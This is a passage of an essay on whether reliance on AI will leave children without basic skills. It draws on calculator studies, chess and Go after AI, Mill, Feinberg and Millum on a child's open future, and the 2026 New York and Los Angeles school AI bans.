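Physical skills raise a different problem, because explanation can't replace practice. An AI can explain a paddle stroke, but the learner still needs a boat and many hours on the water. Piailug judged direction partly by feeling through the hull how swells from different quarters crossed, which a student would also have to learn by practicing. AI could make that practice more efficient by comparing the student's guess at the canoe's position with the true one every hour, feedback that Piailug's teachers could never give. The AI may also do a task in a way that people can't copy. If robots performed all surgery for fifty years, with instruments that bend where a wrist doesn't, the AI might have plenty of information about operations but little about how to perform one by hand.

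Recovering a missed skill also takes time. AI tutoring may shorten the 2,220 hours, perhaps by a lot, but the learner still has to put in the rest. An adult who wants to learn one thing can often manage that. It is much harder for an adult who has to learn several earlier skills first, and a whole population in that position would need years of reduced work or leisure to catch up. Aligned AI might make it easy to take those years, since machines would be doing the work. A child who learns at the usual age doesn't have to catch up and can still choose later whether to use the skill.

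### If the AI is what fails

The archive doesn't help at all if people want an old skill back because the AI has stopped, through a war, a cyberattack, or the kind of slow breakdown that Forster imagined. Since the AI both did the work and could teach the skill, they would lose the worker and the teacher together. The Polar Inuit would have been in a similar position if they had lost their kayak builders and the people of Baffin Island in the same winter.

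Whether people could cope with a missed skill depends on whether they can do without it for as long as it takes to learn. The weapons agency could wait a year for its warhead. The Polar Inuit went forty years without kayaks, and their population shrank in that time. A tenant whose assistant is down can wait until next month to dispute the deposit, but a patient with a burst appendix has only a day or two. Since a surgeon takes more than ten years to train, one must already be trained when the patient falls ill.

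As a precaution, a town could keep a copy of a capable model on its own computers, with its own power supply, so that people could still learn from it if systems elsewhere failed. This would work well in a long emergency, when people have months to learn, provided that the computers last and that whatever stopped the other systems doesn't stop this one too. In a short emergency, people wouldn't have time to learn from the model, although it could do some of the work itself.

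The other precaution is to keep some people in practice. A country needs only enough people who can set a bone, spread widely enough, to treat patients and train others while the machines are down. MacKenzie and Spinardi found in the 1990s that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers of nuclear weapons, and that the number was falling fast as people retired. This happened even though the government cared a great deal about keeping the skill and could pay for it.

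## Which lost skills matter, and which survive without being needed

A country can pay a few people to stay in practice at designing bombs or setting bones, but it can't do this for every skill, and each generation drops some. The economist David Autor (2024) lists shoeing horses, setting type and trapping fur as expertise that once paid well, and points out that new technology created the need for oncologists and software engineers. Hardly anyone thinks parents have failed their children because they can't shoe a horse.

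People also depend on each other for nearly everything they use. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, an October 2025 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah repeats the classic example that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Making one alone would take the skills of foresters, miners, chemists and several other trades. Scientists depend on each other too, and two physicists in different fields may barely understand each other. Specialists know so much about their own fields partly because they don't have to know what other specialists know.

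The grandmother who can read a lease can't pull a tooth, grow her own wheat or repair her boiler, and nobody calls her enfeebled. Her granddaughter relies on AI for leases as her grandmother relies on a dentist for teeth. She gets a better letter than she could have written and has more time for things she prefers. Anyone who thinks her loss is serious has to explain why being unable to handle a lease is worse than being unable to pull a tooth.

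### Plato on writing

People have worried about this kind of loss since at least the fourth century BCE, when Plato wrote the *Phaedrus*. In it, Socrates tells a story in which the god Thoth offers writing to Thamus, an Egyptian king, as a recipe for memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people will become forgetful because they will rely on written marks, and that they will think they understand things when they don't. Socrates agrees, and complains that written words can't answer questions.

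Thamus was partly right that writing would weaken memory. Poets in oral cultures knew whole epics by heart, and few people can do that now. But he didn't foresee law, reliable history or science, all of which depend on writing. Appiah adds that we know about his complaint only because Plato wrote it down. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) say people usually respond to calculators, satellite navigation and the internet in the same way, welcoming them while worrying about what they will do to their minds.

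The example of writing is less comforting than it looks, because writing replaced one difficult skill with another. A child needs years to learn to read well enough to use the law books. Appiah's younger colleagues say that working with AI is a craft too, which includes asking good follow-up questions and catching mistakes. That may be true today, but people will need this craft less as AI makes fewer mistakes and gets better at understanding what they mean.

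### What happened with calculators

Calculators are a better precedent because researchers studied their effects on children. In the mid-1970s, according to *Work Shift* (2026), critics warned that calculators would lower the skills of all future generations. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis covered 79 studies from 1969 to 1982. Ellington's *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000) describes their work in detail and adds 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. She published a shorter version in 2003.

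The studies compared students who used calculators with students who learned the same mathematics without them. In some studies, the calculator group kept their calculators for the final test, which measured how well they did with a calculator, while in others they took the test without one, which measured their unaided performance.

| Students | Test with calculators | Test without calculators |
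|---|---|---|
| Hembree and Dessart: low ability | Better at computation and problem solving | No difference |
| Hembree and Dessart: average ability | Better at both | Better at both, but fourth graders were worse at computation |
| Hembree and Dessart: high ability | Better at problem solving only | No difference |
| Ellington: all students | Better at both | Better at problem solving; basic skills better or unchanged, depending on age and ability |

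Students who used calculators did at least as well with pencil and paper as those who didn't, except in fourth grade, at about age nine or ten. They also liked mathematics more. An earlier review by Rabe reported that teachers thought students with calculators were more likely to check whether an answer was reasonable. The critics of the 1970s were therefore mostly wrong about the calculators in these studies.

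But the students in the studies were still having ordinary mathematics lessons. In the early 1980s, fewer than one in five American elementary teachers let students use calculators in mathematics lessons. Hembree and Dessart had very few studies of children below third grade, and Ellington found too little data to tell whether students kept their skills over time. The results show that a calculator does little harm to children who are also learning arithmetic from a teacher, but not what happens if schools stop teaching arithmetic because everyone has a calculator.

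The fourth-grade result may support Work Shift's view that calculators eroded mental arithmetic when children got them before they had learned the basics. At about that age, American children are practicing long multiplication and beginning division, so the calculator was doing what they were supposed to be learning. But this is only one result, and Ellington didn't find similar harm in later studies.

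A calculator also leaves more for the student to do than AI does. If a word problem asks how many 12-seat minibuses a school needs for 130 children, a student with a calculator still has to decide to divide 130 by 12 and to round 10.8 up to 11. A chatbot can read the problem, choose the method and explain the answer. This probably explains why Turkish students who practiced with plain GPT-4 did worse in the exam, while most students who practiced with calculators didn't.

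### Appiah's kinds of de-skilling

Appiah thinks the word "de-skilling" covers losses that have little in common. Some are benign because the equipment has gone too, as with Morse code and the telegraph. Others get rid of drudgery, such as scrubbing laundry by hand or, in his view, doing long division on paper.

De-skilling can also be *democratizing*, because more people can do a job that takes less skill. In the 1970s the workers at a Boston bakery were Greek men who judged the bread by eye and nose, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. By the 1990s a computer controlled the baking, and men and women of many backgrounds worked there. The new workers were paid less and knew they weren't really bakers.

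Appiah worries about two other kinds. *Erosive* de-skilling wears away basic abilities with no gain in return, and people may notice the loss only in an emergency, such as when an autopilot fails and the pilot freezes. *Constitutive* de-skilling wears away judgment, imagination, empathy and other capacities that he thinks make us human. People would have shallower conversations, choose from the replies a machine suggested, and stop searching for the right word, but nothing would fail spectacularly.

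He also argues for comparing people who use AI with people who don't, rather than comparing people with machines. In the endoscopist study mentioned earlier, unaided detection fell by six percentage points, but in pooled data from 24,000 colonoscopy patients, AI assistance raised overall detection by roughly 20%. A patient should want the doctor with the AI, even if that doctor has become slightly worse without it.

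This argument is strong for doctors who already know how to do a colonoscopy, but weaker for children, who, as Appiah recognizes, may never have had the skill. His categories are also hard to use in advance, because whether a loss counts as erosive depends on whether people get something in return, and parents may not know that until their children have grown up.

### What makes a loss serious

Four questions can help to judge which skills matter before they are lost. One is whether other skills depend on the skill. People can learn to edit a newspaper without learning to set type, so typesetting could disappear while editing survives. But a child who can't read will struggle to learn history, law or chemistry from anything but conversation.

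A lost skill also matters less if some people still have it. The United States Naval Academy brought back basic lessons in navigating by the stars because it feared an enemy might jam satellite signals. Most sailors will never need a sextant, but a few who can use one might be enough to guide a fleet. Appiah calls abilities like this *reserve skills*. They work only for things one person can do for another.

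People may also need a skill to judge a tool's work or to decide what they want from it. A patient who knows nothing about dentistry can tell whether her tooth still hurts, but a tenant who can't follow an argument may not be able to tell whether a letter the AI wrote for her is bad. Even losing the dispute might not show her, since she could lose for other reasons. If the AI is reliable, checking its work matters less, but choosing what to ask for matters just as much.

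The last question is whether people can learn the skill later, and how long that would take. Losing a skill that an adult can learn in a weekend matters little, even if almost everyone has forgotten it, as long as someone or something can still teach it. The loss is much more serious if the skill takes ten years to learn or, like a first language, depends on an early start.

The table applies these questions to four skills. The answers are rough judgments, since few researchers have tested them directly.

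| | Do other skills depend on it? | Would a few experts be enough? | Do people need it to judge AI or choose their aims? | Can adults learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | A few, mainly in algebra | Yes | Rarely | Yes, quickly if they know their tables |
| Map reading | Perhaps a sense of where places are | Yes, if they are spread out | Sometimes | Yes, in days |
| Extended writing | Probably, including building an argument | For some purposes | Often | Yes, but slowly |
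| Moral judgment | Yes, most dealings with other people | No | Yes | Unclear |

Long division is a small loss. Suppose someone wants to divide 4,836 by 12 but accidentally types 1.2, so the calculator gives 4,030 instead of 403. They can catch the mistake without long division by estimating that the answer should be about 400, since 4,800 divided by 12 is 400. Children have usually learned to estimate partly by doing sums on paper, so a school that drops long division should find another way to teach estimation.

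Map reading is similar. A driver needs only a rough idea of the region to notice that a phone is giving directions to the wrong one of two villages with the same name. Mountain walkers need more skill, but they can take a course before they go. The more serious risk is that satellite signals fail everywhere at once, so a country needs enough ambulance drivers and sailors who can navigate without them.

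It is harder to tell whether losing the skill of extended writing would matter. Most people never write anything long after they leave school, and they could dictate a rough idea to an AI and get back a good essay. But Appiah, who teaches at New York University, says a term paper teaches students to build an argument step by step and weigh evidence, and that conversation can't easily replace it. The grandmother found out whether she had a case by trying to write it down. If her granddaughter could learn to test an argument another way, such as by defending it aloud against an AI that kept objecting, she might not need to write the letter. Appiah thinks schools may have to rely more on speaking. It would be a mistake to give up essays before anyone knows whether spoken argument can teach the same skills.

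Moral judgment does badly on nearly every question. A few experts can't preserve it for everyone else, because each person has to decide how to treat a friend or what to do with her life. Suppose the granddaughter quarrels with her best friend and asks her assistant what to say. It suggests a kind and honest apology, she sends it, and they make up. If she always does this, she may never learn to recognize when she has been unfair. She could ask the assistant whether she was unfair, but she would still have to decide whether to accept its answer, with little practice at making such decisions.

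On the other hand, people have always asked parents, priests and friends what to do, and good advice helps them learn to judge for themselves. An assistant that asked the girl how her friend might see the quarrel could teach her more than most adults would. Children also still have to get along with each other at school, where they can't consult an assistant before every remark. Appiah gives no evidence that AI has weakened anyone's moral judgment, and such a decline would be hard to measure. The case for protecting moral judgment is that losing it would be very bad, and people who had lost it might not be able to tell.

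### Chess after the computers won

Many skills will prove unimportant when judged by these questions. People might still learn them for their own sake, although Russell expects effort to fade once society stops rewarding it. The usual counterexample is chess, which people still learn even though IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and a phone can now beat any human player.

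Chess has since become more popular, at least online. Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million, according to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026). Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Averre credits the pandemic, smartphones and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. The account totals overstate the number of players, since some people have several accounts and others sign up and never return, but 30 million games a day means that many people still play.

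### Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go, an East Asian board game, is about how well people play. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. For each move, they used KataGo, a later program that also plays better than any human, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move KataGo rated best.

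The quality of the moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The researchers also scored each game for novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. A game scored 50 if that happened at move 10, and 52 if it happened at move 8. Novelty scores jumped after AlphaGo, even though it gets harder to be original as the number of recorded games grows.

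New moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, a new move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points. This eases the worry that people who learn from the same AI will all do the same thing, although the data stop in 2021.

Memorizing the programs' moves may explain some of the professionals' improvement, but not all of it. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they looked only at moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total. Moves 21 to 50 also got better. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that no one has played before, so players can hardly have memorized the answers. Players also responded better when their opponents did something the AI wouldn't have done.

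Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked Go player, studies KataGo for most of his waking hours before a match. He says in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) that he constantly thinks about why it chose a move. His moves match AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% among the players in a Korean study. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won two.

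In *go lives*, Frank Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse about the match. Morse says that professionals lose about 90% of their casual games against another strong program with the same handicap. KataGo was playing without some of its settings for handicap games, so the result may overstate Shin Jinseo's strength. Morse also says that Shin won the second game partly because he had memorized a long and complicated corner sequence by studying KataGo. Even so, Shin had no help from AI during the match, and he had prepared mostly by practicing with AI.

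Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who copy AI's moves instead of developing their own style, and a debate about whether this has made the game less creative. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat. His retirement doesn't outweigh the improvement among other players, but it shows that some people do get discouraged.

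### Would a whole generation learn to write?

Chess and Go show that people don't stop learning a skill just because a machine does it better. They are special cases, though, because their rules forbid outside help. A chess player who uses a computer during a game is cheating, and a Go professional wins prize money for beating other people, so the skill still pays, at least for the best players. A tenant can use AI to write to her landlord without cheating, and the landlord doesn't care who wrote the letter.

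Amateurs are a better test of Russell's claim, since most of them play only for fun. But even if every Chess.com account belonged to a different person, the site's members would be only about 3% of the world's population. That is enough people to keep chess alive, but it would be a disaster if so few could read, which nearly nine in ten adults can do now. Chess is also enjoyable almost from the first day, because a beginner can play another beginner, while a child learning to read or subtract fractions has to work for months or years before it becomes interesting. And children who learn chess from a book or an app can usually read already.

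Music may be a better guide to what happens when people no longer need a skill to get what they want. Appiah describes middle-class homes in nineteenth-century Europe, where people who wanted to hear a Brahms symphony played it themselves as a piano duet. After the gramophone arrived, the pianos went unused. Conservatories still train superb pianists, and many children still take lessons, but far fewer families need someone who can play. The music survived, and people could hear much more of it, but playing it changed from an ordinary accomplishment into a hobby.

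Exercise is a more worrying comparison, because people need it for their health. Farm work and walking once kept most people active. Machines made that effort optional, and athletes went on to break old records. But the World Health Organization estimates that about four in five adolescents get less exercise than it recommends, although most of them have surely heard that it is good for them. If reasoning and writing became optional in the same way, some people might become brilliant essayists and debaters while most rarely practiced either skill.

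If adults insist, children can learn things they wouldn't have chosen to learn. Many schools still teach long division about fifty years after calculators became cheap, though few ten-year-olds would choose it.

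## Who may accept dependence on a child's behalf

Adults decide for a ten-year-old both when they make her learn long division and when they let her skip it. An adult who gives up a skill of his own decides mainly for himself. In the family with the landlord, the father knew what he was giving up when he let an assistant write his letters, and if he regretted it he could start writing them again, though slowly and with some frustration. The assistant had already been writing them for years by the time his daughter was old enough to have an opinion about it.

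The contrast isn't perfect, because an adult may not notice how far a skill has faded, and a surgeon who stops operating for twenty years may never fully recover it. But the father risked his own abilities, while other people risked his daughter's. They couldn't have left the decision to her, because a four-year-old can't weigh up the next twenty years. A parent who keeps the assistant away from her is choosing for her just as much as one who switches it on.

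### Mill on adults and children

The best-known argument for leaving the father alone is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good isn't a sufficient reason. He thought people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who might interfere, and he also valued choosing for its own sake. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* quotes his remark that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode."

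Mill wouldn't have admired the father's choice, because he believed that people develop judgment only by using it. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn and try legal cases, and thought that replacing even the imperfect people of his own day with them would be a considerable loss. But in his view, disapproval gave nobody the right to interfere. His one exception was that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all later freedom. Relying on an assistant for letters is very different, because the father can stop tomorrow.

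None of this protects a parent's decision about a child. Mill applied his principle only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and he complained that the public treated a man's children almost as parts of him. He also wrote that having a child with no fair prospect of feeding its body and training its mind was a moral crime against the child and against society. Magnusson (2018) quotes a similar passage, in which Mill calls it "a crime against that being" to create someone without the ordinary chances of a desirable life.

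Mill wanted the state to enforce education without running most of it, because he feared that state schools would make everyone alike. Parents would choose how to educate their children, and public examiners would test every child, beginning with reading. If a child couldn't read by a certain age, the father might have to pay a fine, and the child would go to school at his expense. The examiners would test children again each year on more subjects, so that they also kept what they had learned. In effect, Mill proposed a legal minimum for what every child must be able to do unaided.

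Mill thought that a man who drinks until he can't support or educate his children deserves blame for failing them, though not for the drinking. By the same reasoning, the father may let his own writing lapse, but he still owes his daughter an education. He doesn't have to teach her to read a lease himself, as long as he makes sure that a school or a good AI tutor does.

### Rights held in trust

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to work out exactly what adults owe to the person a child will become. His 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* sorts rights by who can have them. Adults and children both have a right not to be assaulted, but only adults have a right to choose their own religion. Children have a right to food and care because they depend on others for them, and they also have what he called *rights-in-trust*. These resemble adults' rights to make their own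 choices, but a child can't use them yet, so the adults around her must save them for her.

Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), quotes Feinberg's main illustration, in which a two-month-old baby can't walk yet, but someone who cut off its legs would already be violating its right to walk down the street later. Feinberg called such rights together the right to an open future. Adults violate it if their actions now guarantee that "certain key options will already be closed" when the child grows up. Failing to teach a skill could close options too, though far less brutally. For example, the granddaughter could reach twenty unable to follow a contract because nobody taught her how.

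Feinberg tested the idea on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three fathers refused to send their children, who were fourteen or fifteen, to school after eighth grade. The fathers were Amish, a Christian farming people who avoid much modern technology, and they argued that high school would draw the children away from their faith and way of life. The Court ruled for the parents.

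According to Bandman's *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), Justice William O. Douglas thought a girl like fifteen-year-old Barbara should have a say, since she might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer." Justice Byron White voted for the parents because missing two years of school was a minor loss for the children, while requiring those years might decide whether the Amish survived. He said he would have seen the case differently if their religion had forbidden school altogether.

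Commentators disagree about Feinberg's verdict. Bandman writes that he sided with White and accepted the outcome, which Bandman finds puzzling because Feinberg wanted children to grow up with as many opportunities as possible. *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* says that he disputed the decision but preferred White's opinion to the majority's. Bandman also doubts that two years of schooling matter so little, and asks how many teenagers who leave after eighth grade come back for eleventh.

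The ruling gives less support to parents who accept dependence on AI than it might seem to. The Amish children could read, write and do arithmetic by fourteen, and after leaving school they learned farming and housekeeping from skilled adults. The majority relied on this in judging that someone who left the Amish could still earn a living. The parents and the state were therefore arguing about which skills to pass on. A child whose assistant writes her essays learns neither the skills the state wants taught nor those of her parents. If AI did her reading and writing throughout, she could attend school until she was eighteen and still be closer to White's hypothetical child who never went to school than to Barbara.

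But if Barbara left, she would have had to compete with people who had finished high school. If everyone the granddaughter's age relies on AI, her career could be as open as anyone else's, and if AI does most jobs, writing better may not get her one. The options she loses are mostly outside work, such as handling a dispute by herself or judging whether a politician's argument deserves her vote.

### Every upbringing closes something

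Claudia Mills (2003) objected in *The child's right to an open future?* that no parent can keep a child's future open in general. A girl who practices the piano every afternoon isn't learning to swim competitively. If her parents have her try a dozen activities instead, she may not get far enough in any of them to learn what it offers. Raising her in one religion makes her less likely to adopt another, but showing her a little of each deprives her of the experience of growing up inside a faith.

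There is also no obvious way to count options. If a child learns Spanish, that could count as one new option, or as one for every person she could then talk to. Unless someone can say which count is right, parents can't know how to follow an instruction to give a child as many options as possible.

Millum argues that requiring parents to keep as many of their child's options open as they can would be absurd even if they could do it. He imagines a father, Graeme, whose local sect admits only people baptized as babies. The baptism would be free, take place at home and commit his daughter to nothing, but if Graeme refuses, she can never join. Under this requirement, refusing would violate her rights. A mother would also violate her son's rights by taking a better job in another city, where his new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. Hardly anyone would accept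 either conclusion.

Millum also finds a gap in Feinberg's argument. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If a man lends someone his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A baby hasn't decided anything, so Feinberg needs another reason to count decisions the baby will make in twenty years. The example of cutting off a baby's legs doesn't provide one, because doing that would be wrong even if the baby were never going to walk.

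Millum's criticism undermines Feinberg's derivation more than Feinberg's conclusion. Millum finds it plausible that children have a claim to a reasonable range of skills and choices, but he objects that Feinberg provides no method for deciding what belongs in that range. In *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that whatever is justified in the idea of such a right rests on children's interests, or on other rights that few people dispute.

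A narrower version of the right would protect only basic competences, the abilities a person needs for almost any life she might choose. It wouldn't oblige anyone to pay for piano lessons, for example. For skills that AI could take over, the four questions about which losses are serious help decide which ones count as basic. Reading clearly does, and so does following and testing an argument. Long division doesn't, and essay writing is a borderline case.

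### How much of a child's life parents may shape

Basic competences leave most of an upbringing undecided, and philosophers disagree about how much of the rest parents may decide. The philosopher Matthew Clayton sets some of the strictest limits on parents. Many liberals believe that a state shouldn't use its power to promote a religion or an ideal of the good life, since citizens can't easily escape the state and reasonably disagree about such things. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Clayton argues that parents hold a similar power over children, who didn't choose their family and can't leave it. He concludes that parents may teach a child to be fair and honest, but shouldn't enroll her in their own religion before she can decide about it for herself.

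William Galston, an American political theorist, gives parents much more freedom. He argues in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) that living by one's deepest convictions includes raising one's children in them, and that a free society should tolerate families that don't prize independent thought. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift take a middle position in *Family Values* (2014). They think children need an intimate relationship with a parent, which would be impossible if the parent hid everything she cared about. So parents may share their enthusiasms and beliefs with a child, but may not mold the child however they like.

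Other accounts also tie parents' authority to the child's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) describes a parent as a custodian who has special authority over a child and in return must, to a limited extent, organize their own life around the child's welfare. In *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), Peter Vallentyne concludes that parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than people generally think.

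Dependence on AI is an odd case in this dispute because few parents choose it out of conviction. The Amish fathers went to court and paid fines for their convictions. A parent who lets the assistant do a child's homework is usually just tired, and Galston's argument doesn't cover that. Some parents may sincerely believe that essays waste hours a child should spend on music and friends, and Galston would take that seriously. But he also holds that people must be able to leave the community they grew up in, which requires knowing something about other ways of life and being able to take part in them. Even these parents would therefore have to make sure their child learned the basics.

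Clayton's rule also restricts parents who dislike AI. A mother who makes her daughter write essays because she thinks struggle builds character is imposing an ideal of the good life similar to Mill's. A better reason would be that her daughter will need to tell good arguments from bad ones whatever she ends up believing.

### A finished essay by bedtime

Even if an assistant is aligned, someone has to decide whom it serves when the user is a child. Suppose a ten-year-old girl has to write a page on whether zoos should exist. It is Sunday evening, she hasn't started, and she asks her assistant to write the whole essay for her.

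| Whom the assistant serves | What it does on Sunday | What she can probably do at eighteen |
|---|---|---|
| The child as she is now | Writes the essay, with a few spelling mistakes if she asks for them | Little without help, unless she happened to want to learn |
| Her parents | Whatever they have asked for, such as the essay, hints, or no help until she has tried | As much as they insisted on |
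| The adult she will become | Asks what she thinks about zoos and gets her to write the first paragraph | Write and test an argument, if the assistant was right that she would need to |

There is a case for serving the child as she is. A ten-year-old has opinions and some ability to act on them, and Millum thinks this partial autonomy deserves some respect. She may also want more than one thing. Students who tried out AI programs in New York told Jo Anne Simon, a state assembly member, that they wanted to think critically and didn't want AI to give them the answer. In NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Simon adds that young people "don't necessarily know the difference." An assistant could ask the girl on a calmer day how she would like it to help. On Sunday evening, though, her wishes are clear, and if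 the assistant grants the same request every week, she won't learn to write.

Having the AI serve her parents is closer to how societies already treat children. Parents know her, love her and look after her every day. But she then depends on how attentive they are and what they ask for. A father who no longer writes anything himself may check only that the homework is finished. Her parents may also disagree with each other, or with the teacher, who set the essay because the girl needed practice.

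An assistant that serves the future adult comes closest to Feinberg's idea. It could still help with some requests, such as writing to the teacher to ask for two more days if the girl had a fever, or checking her spelling once she had a draft. But it would have to judge which skills she will need. If it tried to keep as many of her options open as possible, she would spend all evening practicing. It would do better to protect a short list of basic skills and otherwise let her live as a ten-year-old.

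### Whether aligned AI would let it happen

An aligned AI could still let a child grow up helpless, depending on whom it serves, though some people will reply that such an AI wouldn't be truly aligned. Their reply is nearly true by definition if the assistant serves the future adult. If it serves the parents, the reply is true only for children whose parents care about the skill and keep caring. The reply is false if the assistant serves the child as she is, because it could do exactly what the girl wanted every day for eight years and she still wouldn't be able to write an essay.

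Russell's design tends to favor the future adult. In what he calls an *assistance game*, the machine starts out uncertain about what a person wants and treats her behavior as evidence, but it must allow for mistakes. If a chess player makes a losing move, a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. Similarly, a machine that took the girl's request at face value might conclude that she doesn't mind never learning to write. A better machine would take the request as evidence that she was tired and it was late.

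Russell's question of which version of a changing person a machine should help matters more for a child than for almost anyone else. A ten-year-old may want an assistant to write her essay and at twenty-five wish she had written it herself, though what she wishes by then will depend partly on how the assistant helped her grow up. Russell also mentions averaging over time, but someone has to choose the weights, and the girl is too young to do it. If every year from ten to eighty counts equally, the ten-year-old has one share in 71, and her wish for a free evening might always be outweighed. If the present counts for much more than that, the assistant writes the essay for her.

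Russell describes a result that may offer a way around the problem. Even a machine with no information about a person's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which expand the set of things she can do. This is close to a mathematical version of the open future, but the designers would again have to decide what to count. If they count what the girl can do with the assistant's help, she can already produce an excellent essay on any subject, so learning to write would add little and the assistant would write for her. If they count only what she can do without it, learning to write would add a lot and the assistant would teach her.

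A ten-year-old could switch off a demanding assistant and use an obliging one instead. The researchers in Sierra Leone prevented this by locking every account. An assistant that serves the adult a child will become therefore needs support from the adults around the child, who would have to deal with every other assistant the child can reach, including those on friends' phones.

Such an assistant might also have to overrule her parents, and then a company would in effect be deciding how other people's children grow up. Bandman distinguishes a trustee, who acts for someone else with a good deal of discretion, from a guardian, who protects what belongs to that person and has much less discretion. Parents would have reason to prefer a guardian, meaning an assistant that protected a published list of basic competences and otherwise did as they asked. They might still object to the list, but they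 could read it and argue about it in public.

### Two cities decide for the children

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States made part of this decision. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), from the NYC Mayor's Office, sets out New York's policy. For the 2026–27 school year, students from the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade may not use generative AI at school. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two thirds of the city's public school students. High school students get two 45-minute lessons a year about AI, and up to 50,000 of them can use one of five approved programs with a teacher supervising. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

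Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI for all students on district-issued devices. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools if they had taken digital citizenship lessons and read the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive. The change surprised parents and the school board, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). In Chicago, school board candidates are signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, Axios reports in *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

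Mayor Zohran Mamdani's reasons for New York's ban sound a lot like Feinberg's. He wants schools to give students the knowledge and independence to build "a future of their own choosing." He also compares AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a sixteen-year-old can learn to use. The comparison fits some risks of AI, but not the loss of skills. A stove is dangerous because a child may use it badly, whereas the girl with the zoo essay uses her assistant well. She is more like a child whose family orders takeout every night and who reaches sixteen without having cooked.

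Mamdani also said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research funded by companies that stand to profit. The trials described earlier do little to contradict him, since Google's own team ran the Sierra Leone trial and the Tennessee trial showed little benefit from the chatbot itself. But no trial has shown harm in primary school children either, so for the youngest children the ban is a precaution.

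A precaution can be reasonable when a loss would be hard to reverse and waiting does little harm. A seven-year-old loses very little by going a year without chatbots, but a disabled child could lose a great deal, so New York makes exceptions. Ailish Brady, the mayor's adviser on education, gave the example of students with severe cerebral palsy, who can write whole papers with software that follows their eyes. The software opens their futures in the sense Feinberg meant, because it types for them while they still do the thinking.

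The bans are a milder use of public authority than the law in *Yoder*. Wisconsin tried to make parents do something they believed was wrong, while New York and Los Angeles only control what happens at school or on school devices. Many parents also wanted the bans. Klein (2026) writes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that both grew out of parents' concern about technology in schools. A mother who wants her son to have an AI tutor in class has lost that option, but she can still give him one at home.

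The same freedom is the bans' main weakness. The girl writes her essay about zoos at home on Sunday, and New York's policy doesn't stop the assistant from writing it for her. When a reporter raised this, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, promised support for teachers and conversations with parents. The ALEKS records suggest that older students lose practice mostly when they work unsupervised, and in a classroom a teacher supervises them. A classroom ban may also remove some of the better uses, such as teacher-led tutoring of the kind used in Sierra Leone.

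Mill's scheme would deal with homework more directly. A school could let families use whatever they liked at home, and several times a year test every child's reading, writing and arithmetic under supervision and without AI. It would then give extra teaching to anyone who fell below a set standard. Parents would keep their say over how their children learned, but couldn't opt them out of learning to read. The main drawback is that a test can only show that a child has already fallen behind, so testing would have to start early and happen often.

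Chris Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that Los Angeles first banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it a month later, but both were moving toward allowing it by the following summer. For its current ban, New York has asked a group of students, parents, teachers and experts to study the results and recommend what to do next year. Because the ban covers every younger child in the system, the group can't compare children who have AI at school with those who don't. It would have to test what children can do without AI at the start and end of the year, and find another city that allows AI and is willing to give the same tests.

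## What the children would have chosen

If New York runs such tests, it may find that children who use AI write badly without it, and the children may not mind. Anyone who thinks adults have wronged these children has to explain how. A natural answer is that the children missed something they would have chosen to learn. The granddaughter who can't read a lease never agreed to depend on her assistant to read one for her. On this argument, her parents wronged her because she would have refused if they had been able to ask.

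### Consent that nobody gave

*Hypothetical consent* is agreement that a person would have given under stated conditions but did not give. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. A doctor would normally need her permission. She can't give it, but she would have if she had been awake, so it seems the doctor may go ahead.

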